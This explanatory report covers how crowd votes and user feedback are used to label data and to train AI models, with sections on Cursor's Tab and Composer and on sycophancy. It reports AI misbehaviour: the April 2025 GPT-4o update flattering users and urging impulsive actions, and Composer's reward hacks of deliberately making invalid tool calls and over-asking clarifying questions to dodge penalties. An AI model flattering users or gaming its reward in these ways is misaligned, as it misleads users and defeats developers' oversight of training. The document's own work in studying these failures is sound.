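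### Choosing which items people see

Volunteers' time is limited, so projects also have to decide which items need more votes. Galaxy Zoo usually collects about 40 votes per galaxy, far more than most galaxies need.

*Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) used old Galaxy Zoo votes to test a method that needs fewer votes. After each answer, a program used the volunteers' estimated reliability to calculate the probability that the current consensus was right. Once that probability was high enough, the program retired the galaxy, or stopped collecting votes on it. On the question of whether a galaxy was smooth, this method took one-seventh of the effort and reproduced more than 95% of the original labels.

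The Cosmic Dawn round used a neural network, Zoobot, to reduce the number of votes needed in a live project. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images, and the team fine-tuned Zoobot on the results. For each of the remaining 30,676, Zoobot predicted what share of volunteers would say that the galaxy had features or a disk. If it was 90% confident that the share would be below 20%, the system hid the galaxy from volunteers. Each week, the team retrained Zoobot on all the votes so far and ran it again on every galaxy that hadn't reached its full number of votes, so a galaxy hidden one week could return the next.

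The system retired 77.8% of the second batch early, after an average of six votes each, and 528 galaxies never reached a volunteer. The whole batch averaged 14 votes per galaxy instead of 40. Most of the galaxies retired early were smooth ones, which volunteers find dull.

Zoobot learns to predict the fraction of volunteers who would give each answer about a galaxy, so a galaxy that 60% of people call featured can be labeled 60% featured for training. A majority label would lose the information about how divided the volunteers were.

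It also makes it practical to ask fewer people about each galaxy and cover more galaxies. For images from the Euclid space telescope, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, requested only five votes each for 110,000 of their 114,000 galaxies. They hypothesized that the greater variety would help the model more than the noisier labels would hurt it. To measure the model's accuracy, they had 25 volunteers look at each of another 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. Volunteers will never see most of the roughly 100 million galaxies that Euclid will eventually capture in detail, so the quality of the model matters more than that of any one label.

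Gravity Spy matches each item's difficulty to the volunteer's skill. Its volunteers sort glitches, short bursts of noise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, by their shapes in an image. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gravity Spy* that a model first classifies each glitch. Beginners get the glitches that the model classifies with high confidence, and they choose between two classes or "none of the above". Volunteers advance by correctly classifying images that experts have already labelled. The most advanced volunteers get the glitches that are hardest for the model to classify, some of which turn out to be new types.

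Gravity Spy has about two dozen classes instead of thousands of species, so it can keep a confusion matrix for each volunteer. It combines the volunteers' answers with the model's confidence and retires a glitch when the combined score is high enough. If the score is still too low after a set number of votes, the glitch goes to more experienced people. In an experiment, volunteers who worked through the levels were more accurate and contributed more than those who saw every class from the start.

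This arrangement depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. At the start of LIGO's fourth observing run, in 2023, it classified a new kind of glitch with high confidence as a "Whistle", one of the two classes that beginners see first, so the least experienced volunteers received its mistakes. The team had also designed a fuller statistical model to estimate volunteers' ability and decide labels at the same time, but never used it because volunteers who correctly disagreed with a confident but mistaken classifier would have found it harder to advance.

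### When there is no single right answer

Whether a comment is helpful or fair depends partly on who is judging, whereas a plant has a correct name even if no voter knows it. If most voters share a political outlook, a majority vote on comments will favor the ones that group likes.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a bridging rule, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the model behind the rule:

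rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and h is the rater's general leniency. The rater's viewpoint, f, and the note's slant, g, can each be positive or negative, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The system has no labels for who is on which side, and it estimates all these numbers together by choosing the values that best reproduce the ratings.

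A note is published only if its i is at least 0.40, its g is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X recalculates the scores every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

A simplified example has 100 equally lenient raters, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1, and a baseline of 0.3. All 90 rate note A helpful, and all 10 rate it unhelpful. Note B's ratings average 0.8 in each group.

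| | Average rating | Helpfulness (i) | Slant (g) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

Note A has the higher average, but in the model, shared viewpoint accounts for much of its support. The terms add up to the majority's rating of 1 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and the minority's rating of 0 (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). Adding more people to the majority would raise note A's average without raising its i.

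Bridging has drawbacks. The calculation pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so some notes that people on both sides like stay hidden until more ratings arrive. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X gives each person only one viewpoint number, to avoid fitting quirks in the data. One number can't show that two people agree about taxes but disagree about a war. Bridging also measures cross-party approval rather than accuracy, so a true note will fail if one side refuses to accept it. Raters may lose standing for supporting notes that the system rates unhelpful, which gives them a reason to guess the outcome instead of giving their own view. X has added separate protections against coordinated accounts.

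*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using Community Notes ratings to train language models to write notes. Developers would first train a model to predict how different types of users would rate a draft. They would then combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept (i) and use it as the reward signal, so a draft that only one side would rate highly would receive a low reward.

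An obvious weakness of this research proposal is that the note-writing model could learn phrasing that scores well with the simulated users on both sides without making its notes more accurate. It would be trained against predicted ratings, much as Meta's chatbot was trained against predicted hearts. Ratings from real people on a sample of the new notes would help reveal a gap between predicted and actual approval, but someone would still have to look up the facts to check accuracy.

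### Should experts count for more?

Giving experts' votes more weight is easiest to justify when votes are scarce and skill varies widely. On Pl@ntNet, requiring a second vote would discard most observations, including many of rare plants that only a specialist can name. Counting all votes equally also lets beginners outvote experts wherever beginners are the majority.

The case for equal votes is that they require a second person to check every label. Under Pl@ntNet's rule, someone who has correctly identified eight garden flowers can validate a sedge alone, because the weight isn't specific to any group of plants. The formula also counts successes without subtracting mistakes. A user with 100 species right and 1,000 other identifications wrong has the same weight, 8.23, as one with 100 right and none wrong. And once a user can validate labels alone, each new species they upload counts as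 correct unless someone objects, which raises their weight further.

Supporters of weighting can reply that these labels are provisional, since other users can still outvote them. They can add that under equal voting, two beginners who make the same mistake satisfy the two-thirds rule, while Pl@ntNet would require a third beginner to agree.

The first reply is weak because a label can be outvoted only if someone else looks at it, and most of the observations in the Pl@ntNet study never got a second vote. The second reply is stronger because a second vote is a useful check only if the voter knows the plant.

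Galaxy Zoo's experience suggests that the choice matters much less when each item gets dozens of votes on a question most people can answer. For plants, the evidence favours giving experts more weight, but it doesn't justify letting someone validate any plant alone after identifying eight species. Pl@ntNet could send a random sample of single-vote labels to a second specialist to find out how often those labels are wrong and whether the threshold should be higher.

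## Changing the model: training methods and how often to update

An operator can use feedback to change a model's weights, a small add-on to those weights, or only the model's instructions. These options differ in what they can teach the model, how easy they are to reverse, and how often the operator can practically repeat them.

### What an update can change

Retraining all the weights, as Cursor did with Composer, gives a model the most room to learn but is also the most expensive option. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list its drawbacks as the need for training infrastructure, new evaluation and safety checks for every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones.

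An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones. In the usual design, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the adapter multiplies two thin grids of numbers together and adds the result to a large grid in the model. A large grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. An operator can store a separate adapter for each customer, and removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. But while it is attached, an adapter can do as much damage as full retraining. Kongsilp's nightly runs changed only an adapter, and many still collapsed.

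The remaining option is to freeze the weights and keep a store of written notes, which the model consults as it works. A chatbot's personal memory does this for one user, but an operator can also share one store among all users.

### Notes for a model with frozen weights

Tablan and colleagues work at The Memory Company, which makes such a store. They tested the store on a simulated bank, where an AI agent serves customers and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times, starting a new conversation each time. An attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

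After each conversation, the agent wrote a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. In one version of the test, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct steps after a failure. The agent without a memory could still search the bank's documents.

| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given the correct steps |
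|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

One model can also use notes written by another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude's notes, and Claude succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral's. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so an operator that switches models has to train a new one.

The agents with memory improved almost entirely on tasks they had already attempted. On their first attempt at each task, the two Mistral agents with memory solved 5 and 9 of the 97 tasks, against 6 for the agent without it. During many of those first attempts, the store already held lessons from other tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this lack of transfer to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. The feedback was also free of errors, unlike real customers' feedback. The results support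 using notes for recurring problems, such as lost bank cards, but they don't show that notes make an agent more capable in general.

Cursor applied the idea in Bugbot, a live product that reviews programmers' proposed code changes. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes how Bugbot drafts rules from people's replies and reactions to its comments, and from what human reviewers write. Bugbot promotes rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful. People can also read the rules and switch off bad ones.

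But notes take up space in the model's input, and that space is limited. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had small models play grid games without being told the rules and write down lessons as they played. The models' success rates rose as the notes grew, then levelled off. The researchers then trained each model to respond without the notes as it would have responded with them. In one game, a model with 1.7 billion weights won 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with notes and 31.1% after this training.

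Notes from a larger model helped the small one less, with scores of only 18.0% before training and 22.7% after. In the bank experiment, each model benefited from the other's notes. The results probably differ because a bank's rules are the same for every model, while a game strategy may be too hard for a small model to carry out.

### Training on accepted outputs

The simplest way to put feedback into the weights is to collect the outputs that people accepted or corrected and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

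loss = −log p(y | x)

A language model writes one token at a time, so the loss of a reply is the sum of the losses of its tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training therefore has the most effect where the model gave the accepted text a low probability.

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy its examples, including their faults. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on chatbot answers from logged conversations, without checking whether users had liked them. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.9 to 73.2, and its score on a test of general requests halved, from 37.9 to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written some of the answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than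 half of the conversations. Using only accepted answers would remove many bad examples, but the model would still learn nothing directly from the rejected ones.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many different inputs. If all of a month's new photographs show beetles, training on them alone can make the model worse at recognising bees, because mistakes on bees don't add to the training error.

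Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. If one photograph in five comes from the archive, a change that makes the model worse at identifying bees raises the loss, and training pushes the weights back. iNaturalist gets this protection by drawing on its whole archive and limiting how many photographs it uses of each common species.

Some operators can't keep an archive of old data for retraining. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, whose prediction models had to cover 25 product configurations in all, with new ones introduced over time. The machines produced too much sensor data to store and retrain on repeatedly. Methods designed to preserve what a model had already learned reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each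 configuration.

Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training began. If q(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving the same reply, the shift in that reply is:

d(y) = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The shift is zero if the reply is as likely as before, and positive if it has become more likely. Its average over replies that the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With R(y) as the reward for a reply, training tries to raise the average of:

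R(y) − β × d(y)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best possible result, the new probability of each reply is proportional to q(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose the reference model ends 10% of its replies with a joke, and the reward signal gives 1 to replies with a joke and 0 to the rest. Training to the best possible result would then give:

| β | Replies that end with a joke |
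|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

A strong penalty limits how much a flawed reward signal can change the model's behaviour, but it limits improvements just as much. It is also computed only on the prompts used in training. If none of them concern medicines, the penalty doesn't measure whether answers about medicines have changed, so an operator may need replay as well.

### Learning from single ratings and from pairs

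Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from replies that each have a single label, good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its name refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. The method gives each reply a value between 0 and 1:

- value of a good reply = σ(β × [d(y) − z])
- value of a bad reply = σ(β × [z − d(y)])

Here z is an estimate of the model's average shift, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The loss is (1 − value) multiplied by a weight that can differ for good and bad replies. Training makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the model's average shift. Because the value levels off at both ends, pushing the same reply further brings less and less benefit.

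Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two replies to the same prompt, one of which someone preferred. It follows from the penalty formula above. If a model has reached the best possible result for some reward, the difference in reward between two replies must equal β times the difference in their shifts. DPO assumes that people are more likely to prefer a reply when its reward is higher, which leads to this loss:

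loss = −log σ(β × [d(preferred) − d(rejected)])

The operator can train directly on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, without first building a model that predicts rewards. Pairs are harder to collect than ratings because most products show one reply at a time, and a thumbs-down on that reply doesn't show what the person would have preferred. When a programmer corrects a coding suggestion, the original and the corrected version make a natural pair.

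The phone maker OPPO found that the choice of training method matters. When people open its assistant, Xiaobu, a model suggests things they might ask. The model writes five suggestions at once, and other software chooses up to three to display (Shi, Chen and colleagues, *InitGen*, 2026). Someone who taps one hasn't necessarily rejected the others, which may have been lower on the screen or never shown. When the engineers tried DPO with pairs of individual suggestions, the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English incoherently or kept writing until it reached the length limit.

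They used KTO instead and labelled each whole set of five good if the user tapped anything in it, and bad otherwise. Users rarely tap, so bad sets far outnumbered good ones, and training on this mixture caused similar breakdowns. Training was more stable when they kept every good set and an equal number of bad ones.

Shi and colleagues also gave each example a weight, since frequent users would otherwise dominate:

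activity weight = σ(average tap rate − tap rate of the user's group) + 0.5

With tap rates measured in percentage points, a group that taps at 2% when the average is 1% gets an activity weight of 0.77. The engineers combined this with a second weight based on how highly OPPO's ranking software had scored the suggestions. Adding the activity weight raised the tap rate among people who seldom tap from 0.78% to 0.85% and left it at about 2% among the rest.

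Xiaobu's model trains daily on a moving window of recent interactions and drops older ones, which is the opposite of replay. That suits a product whose users' interests change quickly. Keeping the reference model fixed from day to day provides some protection against forgetting. If each day's model were compared only with the previous day's, many small shifts could add up to a large one without a large penalty on any day.

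### How Cursor trained Tab

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. It handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so the model had to learn when to show nothing.

One solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning, which is training on a reward signal, to teach Tab itself when to make a suggestion.

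In a simplified version of Cursor's reward signal, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when a is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by staying silent when the chance is below 25%. A reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection sets the threshold at any chosen t. Cursor's actual reward signal also accounted for the size of the suggestion and whether it led to further edits elsewhere in the code.

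To raise the average reward, Cursor used a policy gradient, a calculation of which way to move the weights:

direction of change = average of R(y) × ∇log p(y | x)

The symbol ∇ is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the quantity after it. Here x is the state of the programmer's code and y is what the model did. A positive reward makes the same action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Showing nothing gets a reward of 0, so it has no direct effect, but when training makes a rejected suggestion less likely, some of its probability shifts to showing nothing.

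The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about the same amount of useful help with fewer interruptions.

### Learning from the user's next message

A reward is a single number for a whole reply, while a follow-up message often shows which part of the reply was wrong. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues published in March 2026 uses the model's own ability to understand such messages. It compares the probability of each token in the original reply with the probability the same model would have given it after reading what the user wrote next:

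credit for a token = log [p(token | prompt, user's next message) / p(token | prompt)]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the reply. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes" followed by an explanation, and complains about the explanation. When the model is shown the complaint, the probability it gives to "Yes" might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for a credit of +0.41. The probability of the comma that begins the explanation might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, for a credit of −2.30. Training would then keep the answer and discourage the explanation. If the user's next message is about something else, seeing it barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

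The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations, drawn first from a collection selected for signs of feedback and then from a random sample.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
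| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but they came from ordinary conversations without ratings or human labels. A smaller model improved more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, while its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

The formula doesn't distinguish corrections from personal preferences, so one person's request for vegan pasta would make the model less likely to suggest cheese to everyone. The same property makes the method good at personalisation. In a test with a simulated user, the model learned one set of preferences over 250 exchanges, then quickly reversed its behaviour when the user's preferences reversed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't separate harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

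Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a closely related method in which the company supplied the hints. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the system inserted a list of the available tools at that point and calculated how the model's probabilities would change. It then trained the model towards the new probabilities for that step alone. A task can include hundreds of steps, so one mistake barely affects the final reward, but a hint shows exactly where the mistake was. Cursor used the method alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

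### Composer's five-hour cycle and on-policy data

Composer handled longer tasks than Tab, such as editing several files and running commands. Each five-hour cycle derived rewards from billions of tokens of users' interactions with the live checkpoint and included tests before release.

Jackson and colleagues compared the trained model with an earlier version in a live A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. With Composer 1.5, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%. They gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how certain the two smaller changes are. The training also led to reward hacking, which Cursor had to correct.

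The updates were fast mainly to keep the training data on-policy, meaning that it came from the checkpoint being trained. The policy gradient formula averages over what the current model does. After one update, the model behaves differently, but the stored reactions are to the previous model's behaviour. The operator has to deploy the updated model to learn how people respond to it. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

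An operator can partly correct for old data by giving more weight to actions that the new model takes more often than the old one did. If the old model rewrote a whole file in 1% of cases and the new one does so in 20%, each old example of a rewrite counts 20 times. The result then depends heavily on a few examples, so a handful of unusual users could decide it. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

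On-policy training also seems to cause less forgetting. In the game experiments, Dong and colleagues trained one copy of the model on its own responses and another on responses the model had written with access to the notes. The first won more games and largely kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while the second gradually lost some of that ability.

Live training has drawbacks that a simulation avoids. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, explain that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a real user asks only once. A success on that one attempt could mean that the model did well or that the task was easy, so live training needs very large batches of data to average out the differences. Expensive chips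 also sit idle until users react, and a bad attempt wastes a customer's time as well as computing time.

For these reasons, Cursor taught Composer its basic skills in simulated environments and used live feedback to refine a model that was already good enough to sell.

### Fast updates or slow batches

Frequent updates also helped in recent production systems outside Cursor. In a live test of Xiaobu, daily updates raised the tap rate by 20.1% compared with the same system without them. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily reinforcement learning consistently increased clicks in a ten-day test of a model that suggests searches on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Both tests compared daily updates with none, so neither shows that daily updates are better than weekly ones.

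Taobao's system also shows that on-policy training doesn't always require a new deployment for each step. A second model, retrained every day on real clicks, predicts how likely a user is to click each suggested search. During training, the suggestion model can then write eight new responses to the same input and get a predicted reward for each. Because it learns from predicted clicks, this method carries the same risk as Meta's use of predicted hearts.

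The case for slower updates is that many errors take time to appear. If a programmer finds a bug a week after keeping an edit, a model on a five-hour cycle could have gone through more than 30 checkpoints since then. An operator that waits can discard the example before training on it. Waiting also gives the operator time to gather more votes, check for unusual groups of contributors and run longer tests. A longer collection period also brings in a wider range of people, since five hours of data come mostly from regions where people are awake.

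In Kongsilp's simulations, some models collapsed after a single night of training, which shows that a fast loop can leave little time to catch a problem. A much larger model with billions of tokens of feedback is unlikely to be so fragile, but if its operator consistently misreads reactions, the error would affect a large batch as surely as a small one.

The best update interval therefore depends on how long feedback takes to become reliable and how fast the operator can train. A few hours may be enough for short code suggestions that programmers accept or reject at once. Cassano expected Cursor's interval to grow again as its models took on longer tasks, because users would give their verdicts later. Species labels and medical outcomes need weeks or months. Fine-tuning, KTO and DPO can all use stored data, so they suit slow batches better than the policy gradient does.

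An operator can also update the model more often for some users than for others, since the newest checkpoint needs only some users to produce on-policy data. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building such a loop, suggests starting with users who opt in to new-model experiments. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a similar approach at Cognition, which makes coding agents. Cognition gave a small group early access to an unfinished model and collected their feedback while training continued. Everyone else can stay on a fixed release until the new model has had a longer trial. However, a small group produces less data, and people who volunteer for unfinished software may want different things from other users.

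## When a model learns to please instead of help

A model trained on users' reactions learns to produce whatever people like at the moment they react. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and open a café may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant, click thumbs-up, and discover a year later that it wasn't. They rated the answer sincerely, but before they could know whether the advice was good.

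Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Training on ratings can produce it even if no user lies or asks for flattery. Agreeable replies only need slightly better ratings on average, because training compares so many replies that it can pick up a difference no single user would notice.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The versions differed only in their system prompts. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The baseline had no such instructions.

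The researchers first measured each version's accuracy on factual questions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a different answer. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
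|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate version lowest. Adding flattery to the baseline didn't raise its ratings, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

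The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them. The accuracy scores and the ratings also came from different tasks. The study therefore shows that a model chosen for its ratings could easily be less accurate, but not that people prefer wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

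OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to its reward signals, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much the ratings count:

| Share of the reward from ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
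|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the ratings' share, training still favours the candid reply after either change alone, but favours the flattering one after both.

The updated model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

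Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics, and it chose to rely on the metrics.

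The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. People complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable.

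The rollback didn't end the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to change how it reviews updates. It would:

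- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- consider an early test phase for users who opt in
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

### How much of the problem comes from ratings?

OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for the sycophancy of its April update, but most of a model's sycophancy may come from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights at each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

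After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. The next stage, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Some of the disagreement about causes may come from the tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a user's opinion sways the model from how firmly the model held its original answer. A model that was 55% sure may switch after a slight push, while one that was 95% sure keeps its answer after the same push.

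User ratings may still have contributed to the sycophancy in the April update, despite these results. Yang and colleagues studied standard preference data, not thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, and an average rise of a few points doesn't rule out a large one in a particular update. Meta's experiment with predicted hearts is more direct evidence, because Meta changed the reward signal and helpfulness then fell among real users. The earlier results do suggest that a model could still be sycophantic even if its operator stopped using ratings.

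### What OpenAI has reported since

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward signal in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

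The drop measured in live traffic is more convincing because it comes from a random sample of real replies. But if OpenAI used the same automatic grader for training and measurement, some of the improvement could come from the model learning that grader's quirks.

Later reports focus on related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled emotional reliance among users under 18 better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

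Progress on these measures hasn't eliminated sycophancy. On questions with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain's baseline version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would average 50%. Anthropic also reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

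Users' preferences can also influence a model through business decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. A friendly tone isn't necessarily sycophantic, but a company that reduces sycophancy in training may have commercial reasons to bring some of it back.

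### Composer's two reward hacks

A model can also raise its reward without flattering users or becoming more useful. Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks in which Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties instead of doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarding the example meant it received no penalty for failing.

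Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and an attempt that isn't counted earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on a real attempt, so it does better with one that isn't counted. Cursor's engineers fixed this problem in Composer by counting broken tool calls as failures. Cursor's Tab model learned to withhold weak suggestions for much the same reason, but in that case the engineers wanted the result.

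The second hack was harder to recognise because it consisted of asking clarifying questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky. The reward function didn't penalise asking too many questions. Composer would have ended up making far fewer edits if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

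### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users will object if their work isn't done, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that raising the reward must improve the model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

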